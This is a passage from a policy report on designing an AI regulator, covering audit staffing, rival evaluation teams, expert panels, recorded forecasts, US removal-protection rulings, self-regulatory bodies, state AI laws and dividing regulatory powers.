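They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of full-time audit staff if AI risks remain serious and a few firms still dominate. They call the figures rough. The nuclear row, for example, is based on about 36 officials and a market of only about 540 million dollars, so a small error in either number would change the result by hundreds of staff. Revenue is also a weak guide to the amount of audit work, because a model that sells twice as well does not take twice as long to test.

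Their estimates for individual tests give a second way to calculate how many staff are needed. If the risks prove serious, each of the four most demanding kinds of test could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, or 40 to 400 person-months per model for all four. If five developers each released four major models a year, testing all 20 would take between about 67 and 667 full-time staff. A team of 20 evaluators in each company, 100 in all, would be near the low end of that range.

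Having more staff does not guarantee that a regulator will learn more. The FAA had about 1,800 audit staff, most of them technical, and could demand information whenever it wanted, but it still missed the change to MCAS. Aviation scores near the top for public involvement in the comparison, which covers who audits but not how well they do it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators with limited expertise are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight while the regulator urgently builds its capacity. This is probably the right order, but it makes good judgement by officials even more important.

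### Rival analyses

Competent people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In a 2018 study, 29 research teams analysed one dataset to see whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A regulator that relies on one team's analysis will not know how much the answer depends on that team's choices.

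The FDA deals with this by obtaining data on individual patients and having its own statisticians repeat a company's analysis. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, re-examined patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and reported that its researchers had left out heart problems among people taking the drug. His analysis raised a reasonable doubt about the trial, and the FDA restricted the drug that year. Researchers at Duke University then resolved the dispute by reassessing the trial. They largely confirmed the original results, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

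A rival team can make things worse if officials choose its members for their opinions. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess Soviet military power, and the group overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that people who really disagree stimulate better thinking than people told to play devil's advocate.

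The second team should finish its work before it sees the first team's conclusion. Suppose each team misses a serious fault 30 per cent of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 9 per cent of the time. If the second team reads the first report and adopts its view in half of all cases, both miss it 19.5 per cent of the time. For evaluators embedded in an AI company, this means sending the raw test records to a team outside the company, without the embedded team's report. The second team needs the raw records because the developer's summary may leave out what matters.

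### Outside scientific panels

Panels of outside scientists can bring in expertise that a regulator cannot afford to employ. A study of FDA advisory committees between 2008 and 2015 found that the agency departed from their advice 22 per cent of the time, usually to be stricter. The less common decisions to be more lenient can be important. In 2020 no member of an FDA panel accepted a key study as primary evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. The FDA still approved the drug the following year, and three members resigned. The panel could not stop the approval, but its public vote, like the published memos on eteplirsen, let outsiders see the objections.

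A panel's advice depends heavily on who sits on it. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found in 2014 that FDA advisers with financial ties only to the company under review voted for its product about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for those without ties. Advisers with ties to several competing companies did not show this bias. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* points out that panels are quick and cheap to set up, but that industry can dominate them. Only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and the group's final guidelines dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

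An AI regulator's panel will struggle to find experts with no industry ties, so it would do better to exclude people with a stake in the developer under review rather than everyone who has worked in AI. Panel members should be able to question the embedded evaluators without the developer in the room. According to von Knebel, two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. An AI regulator could respond to its panel in the same way.

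### Recorded forecasts and published uncertainty

Governments can score forecasts from their everyday work as well as from tournaments. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them quite accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Scoring can also reveal a consistent bias in regulators' own predictions. In 2000, three economists compared the predicted and actual costs of American regulations and found that agencies had overestimated the total cost much more often than underestimated it.

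In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 45-year life. That is an average of one every three years, or about an 8 per cent chance of a crash in any three months. The chance in early 2019 should have been even lower, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the expected fleet. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. One crash does not prove the forecast wrong, but the analysts had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and the FAA could have grounded the aircraft while it tested that assumption in a simulator.

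Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an AI evaluator forecasts well, but smaller events are frequent enough to test this. Evaluators embedded in a company could predict whether its next model will pass a particular cyber test, or how many containment failures the company will find in the next quarter. Ten evaluators who each answered five such questions a month would produce 600 scored forecasts a year. They should record their answers where the company cannot see them, since it could otherwise prepare for what they expect. Skill at these questions may not carry over fully to judgements about catastrophe, so the regulator should give more weight to the views of evaluators who score well, but not treat those views as decisive.

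Forecasts are useful to others only if officials say how sure they are. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to build their next models. Burnham read MPs a passage in which the institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go (Byrne, 2026). The government published the letter the day after it was sent, so Parliament and the public could see that the government's own experts did not know. But nobody can later check a phrase like "highly uncertain" against what happened, and different readers will take it to mean different things. When the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues in the 1950s what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

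A regulator can probably admit doubt without losing much public trust if it gives a numerical range. In experiments with 5,780 people, published by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues in 2020, a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more. An AI regulator could therefore publish a range with each major finding, such as a 5 to 20 per cent chance that a model would give real help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. It should also publish how far its rival teams disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. The FAA kept its estimate of 15 crashes to itself, and the public learned of it only at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

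## How a regulator fits with the president, the courts, the states and the industry

A regulator that knows a model is dangerous and has staff who want to act can still fail if someone more powerful stops it. American legislators traditionally protected agencies in four ways. Commissioners served long fixed terms that ended in different years, so no president could replace them all at once. Removal protection meant a president could dismiss them only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. No party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. A few agencies also had their own revenue, which made it harder for Congress to cut off their funding. Since June 2026, Congress can probably no longer give removal protection to most federal regulators.

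### Why removal protection was never enough

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow had already argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that other features matter as much as the traditional ones. One of her main examples was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had most of the traditional protections, but the industries it regulated went to Congress instead. The commission's staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007, and a 1981 law made it rely on industry's voluntary standards wherever these would adequately reduce a danger. The commission also usually had to warn a manufacturer before telling the public about a hazardous product.

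Barkow looked at whether an agency has secure funding, whether its staff may take jobs with the firms it regulates, whether it can publish its own data, whether other agencies can overrule it and whether state officials can enforce the same law. Her evidence comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how much each feature helps prevent capture. Secure funding also depends on the agency's head being willing to take it. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined the next quarter's funds.

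Terry Moe, a political scientist, explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why legislatures create so many weak agencies. A bill often needs votes from people who do not want the agency, and they ask for features that will weaken it. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, business groups wanted the powers it created divided. The Labor Department wrote and enforced the rules, a separate institute did the research, and a separate commission heard appeals. Supporters also weaken the agency, because they fear that opponents will run it after the next election. They write in deadlines and procedures to limit those opponents, but these also constrain officials who share their goals.

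Moe's theory is a reason to look closely at the awkward details of an AI bill. The July FRONTIER text let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. An opponent of regulation might well have requested that, but it could also be the result of poor drafting.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter. He said they did not fit his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that had protected independent agencies.

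The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. An agency exercises executive power when it applies a law to private parties. The FTC did so by writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies. An AI regulator that could write safety rules, fine developers or block models would also be exercising executive power.

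Chief Justice Roberts added that independent agencies had never been free of politics, because escaping the president's control often made them more obedient to Congress. The history of the Consumer Product Safety Commission supports him. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". She is also right, and her point matters more for an AI regulator, which could make or cost one company billions with a single decision.

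Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but a president can now direct several agencies against it at once. He also noted that the administration had made tens of thousands more civil servants easier to dismiss. Congress could try to take powers back from the agencies, but a president would probably veto the bill.

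On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud. The majority held that he had to give her notice and a chance to respond, and that only a serious cause can legally justify removal. The Court has not decided whether he has such a cause, and he may try again to remove her.

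The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection because of its history. The majority traced the Fed to the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. The Fed's governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, and Congress does not set its budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far. Congress probably could not protect an AI regulator by placing it inside the Fed, because the majority wrote in a footnote that its ruling does not suggest that Congress could add powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

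The majority did not rule on special courts, such as the Tax Court, or define the outer limits of executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it is also unclear whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appointed, and what the ruling means for civil servants' job protection. An AI regulator's chief evaluator could fall into either group.

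### Which AI designs survive

The rulings leave the main designs in very different positions:

| Design | Can a president dismiss its leaders at will? | What else limits him? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator in the Commerce Department, as in the three federal bills | Yes | Senate confirmation, required procedures and the courts |
| Sunstein's five-member commission | Yes | The same, plus rules on quorums and votes |
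| Body that only tests models and reports to Congress | Possibly not | It has no power to stop a model |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | No | The board chooses what to propose, but a government agency must approve its rules |
| State regulator | No | Congress would have to override the state's law |

The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority for any decision by a commission. If a five-member commission needs four votes to act and three members are from the president's party, the president needs at least one vote from the other party. Dismissing both opposition members would leave only three members, too few to act.

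This rule works best under a licensing law, because developers waiting for approval would press the president to fill the seats. If the commission could only issue stop orders, a president who disliked regulation could prevent it by dismissing two people.

Creating a body that only tests and reports is a promising way to keep some independence from the president. The majority in *Slaughter* said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own work. One already exists: the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. A similar office could test AI models and report the results to Congress. But if the office itself forced a company to give it access, that might count as enforcing the law against a private party, so it might have to rely on developers' consent or on an executive agency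 to compel access.

### Whether a private board restores independence

Thomas argues that an SRO can recover some of the independence that agencies have lost, because its board is private and the president cannot remove it. But American law limits what a private board may do by itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the limit on giving government power to private bodies to a 1936 case. The Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller rivals. In 1940 it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2025 it confirmed that a private body may make recommendations as long as they need an agency's approval, even if the agency always gives it.

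An AI SRO could therefore write a strict rule, but the rule would not take effect until an official whom the president can dismiss approved it. Thomas accepts that the supervisor must approve every rule. His board would protect the SRO's examiners from dismissal and let them keep collecting evidence under a hostile president, but the SRO still could not impose a rule that the president opposed.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body can enforce federal law. Congress let a private horseracing authority investigate, fine and sue people under the FTC's supervision. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes the court's chief judge as saying that the authority "yields to FTC supervision". In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional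 because the FTC could review a penalty only at the end of the process. Both sides' petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September.

FINRA has faced similar legal challenges. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that an appeals court found FINRA probably cannot lawfully expel a brokerage firm before the government has a chance to review the decision. If the review came weeks later, the firm would already have gone out of business. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that another judge dismissed the same firm's broader case against FINRA in April 2026. An AI SRO that suspended a model on its own authority would invite the objection that succeeded in 2024. Thomas avoids this objection by leaving suspensions to the supervisor, but that puts the most important decision back under the president.

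More government control creates the opposite legal risk. Courts have treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because politicians created it, control its board, define its mission and in practice set its budget. If a court treated an AI SRO the same way, the president could probably dismiss its governors too. Thomas's supervisor could veto governors but not choose them, so his SRO would probably count as private. Congress would still have to give the supervisor enough control to satisfy the coal cases without making the board part of the government.

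### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came under close presidential control a year before *Slaughter*. On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. The order also required it to reconsider the assumption that radiation risk is proportional to the dose, and to reorganise, cutting staff where appropriate. Three weeks later the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he was given none of these reasons. In January 2026 Trump replaced the chair.

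Approvals have come faster. In May 2024, the NRC accepted for review TerraPower's application to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. It planned to finish the review in August 2026 but granted the construction permit in March 2026, after about 22 months. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says the agency is aligned with the administration on speed but is not compromising safety (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

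The president's control may not be the only reason licensing got faster. The NRC had already approved a pair of small test reactors in November 2024, about 14 months after accepting the application, although it had previously reviewed a similar design. Congress had voted by large majorities for faster licensing that summer. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) describes another cause, the NRC's use of AI tools in its reviews.

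Critics think the NRC is giving up too much to approve reactors faster. Politico's E&E News reported in July 2025 that a member of the president's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that other departments had tested. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the NRC had rushed its evaluation of TerraPower's reactor, which lacks a conventional containment building. Supporters can answer that approving safer designs too slowly also does harm, as Fingleton argued in Britain. The TerraPower plant will not run until about 2030, so neither side can yet point to its operating record.

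GAO's *Nuclear Power* reported in September 2026 that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people in two years, roughly a sixth of its workforce. Most of those who left retired voluntarily, and officials also blamed competition from industry. Many federal agencies lost staff in the same period, so the order cannot explain all of the loss. The NRC is trying to work faster with fewer experienced people while rewriting its rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a broad proposal to change licensing and oversight.

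In 2024 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three new powers to help it compete for staff: direct hiring, more flexible pay, and bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people. Congress may give an AI regulator the power to pay engineers well, but a head who wants a smaller agency does not have to use it. A statute could set a minimum number of technical staff and require the head to explain any shortfall to Congress.

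### State laws as a second line of oversight

The president cannot dismiss state officials, so state laws are now one of the few sources of AI oversight outside his control. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has an audit requirement, and California has sued OpenAI. Together, the states have done more to bind frontier developers than Congress has.

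Industry groups and the White House want federal law to override many state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts.

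The case for a federal override of state AI laws has some merit. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Fifty different reporting forms would also waste safety staff's time. But an override without a federal regulator would remove existing duties without replacing them. Congress could instead override a state duty only once a federal duty at least as strong was in force, and let state attorneys general enforce both.

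State regulators can be more lenient than federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found this among bank examiners, especially when local unemployment rose. California depends on the AI industry for jobs and tax revenue. It also lacks the classified information needed to judge some of the worst risks, so it cannot regulate the industry alone.

### Security agencies' claims on findings

Federal security agencies have that information, but they may want to keep a regulator's findings secret or use them. The National Security Agency once found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used a hacking tool that exploited it for about five years. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the tool. In May 2017 attackers used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals.

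A similar conflict arises when an AI evaluator finds that a model can break into a power grid. Security officials may want to study or use the capability, and the developer may want to avoid bad publicity. Both would then gain from keeping the finding secret, like the firm and the environmentalists in Laffont and Tirole's model. The director of national intelligence leads the task force that follows up the 2026 accord, so the conflict could arise even without a new regulator.

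The law could give security officials a short period, such as ten days, to remove dangerous details from a finding. The regulator would still publish whether the model had passed and what the developer had to do, and the full finding would go to the congressional intelligence committees. When officials need longer, for example while a developer repairs a flaw, they should have to request each extension in writing, so that secrecy does not continue by default.

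### AI companies' campaign spending

Developers can also try to change who writes the law. Leading the Future, a political group whose main donors include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI law who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Meta has set up its own groups for state elections.

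These sums are small for the industry, but a few million dollars of hostile advertising can decide a member of Congress's primary. Five developers that each spent just enough on AI to meet the threshold in the July FRONTIER text would together spend 16.7 billion dollars a year, and the 125 million dollars is about 0.7 per cent of that.

In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of political donations and found that most detected little effect on how legislators voted. But those studies could not easily detect bills that legislators never introduced because they had seen a colleague attacked for sponsoring one. Attacking one well-known sponsor may discourage many others at little cost.

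When companies on opposite sides both spend on elections, legislators get some protection, because a candidate attacked by one group may get help from the other. Newcomers and the public get less, because rival developers could still agree on a law that suits them all, such as one with rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

### Dividing powers between regulators

Such influence is harder to gain if developers have to win over more than one regulator. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort explained in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) why this can work even if every regulator is willing to do favours. If each regulator knows only part of what the firm is hiding, he cannot tell how much the firm gains from his silence, and some corrupt bargains fail as a result.

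Suppose a model has a cyber fault. Hiding it is worth 100 to the developer if the model has no other serious fault, but only 40 if it also has a biological one that may delay its release anyway. The two cases are equally likely. A single regulator who tests for both faults knows which case applies, so he can ask for a favour costing the developer up to 100 in the first case or 40 in the second, and the developer will agree either way.

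Suppose that a second regulator does the biological tests and keeps the results to himself. If the cyber regulator asks for 40, he always gets it. If he asks for 100, the developer agrees half of the time, which gives him 50 on average. So he asks for 100, and half the time the bargain fails and he has no reason to hide the fault. The legislature can then secure honest reports with smaller rewards.

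The argument assumes that the regulators do not share information or act together. Two federal agencies whose heads the president can fire at will may do both if he tells them to. After *Slaughter*, dividing power between a federal regulator and either a state or a testing office that reports to Congress therefore offers better protection than dividing it between two federal departments.

Splitting authority between regulators also has drawbacks. If two regulators must both approve a model and each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones, together they will block 19 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent. Two 30-day reviews will take 60 days if one follows the other. Regulators that don't share their findings may miss a danger that appears only when those findings are combined. They could reduce this risk by filing their findings separately and then exchanging all their test records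 before anyone decides on the release.

### Independent regulators in the European Union

European Union law still protects some regulators from the governments that appoint them. It requires national data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". In 2011 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, because a regulator who fears early dismissal may start obeying the government. The AI Office lacks this protection because it is part of the European Commission.

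Independence from ministers has not made every data regulator strict. Ireland's authority oversees many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp 30 to 50 million euros for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Regulators in other EU countries objected, and under EU law their joint board could overrule the Irish authority. The final fine, in 2021, was 225 million euros.
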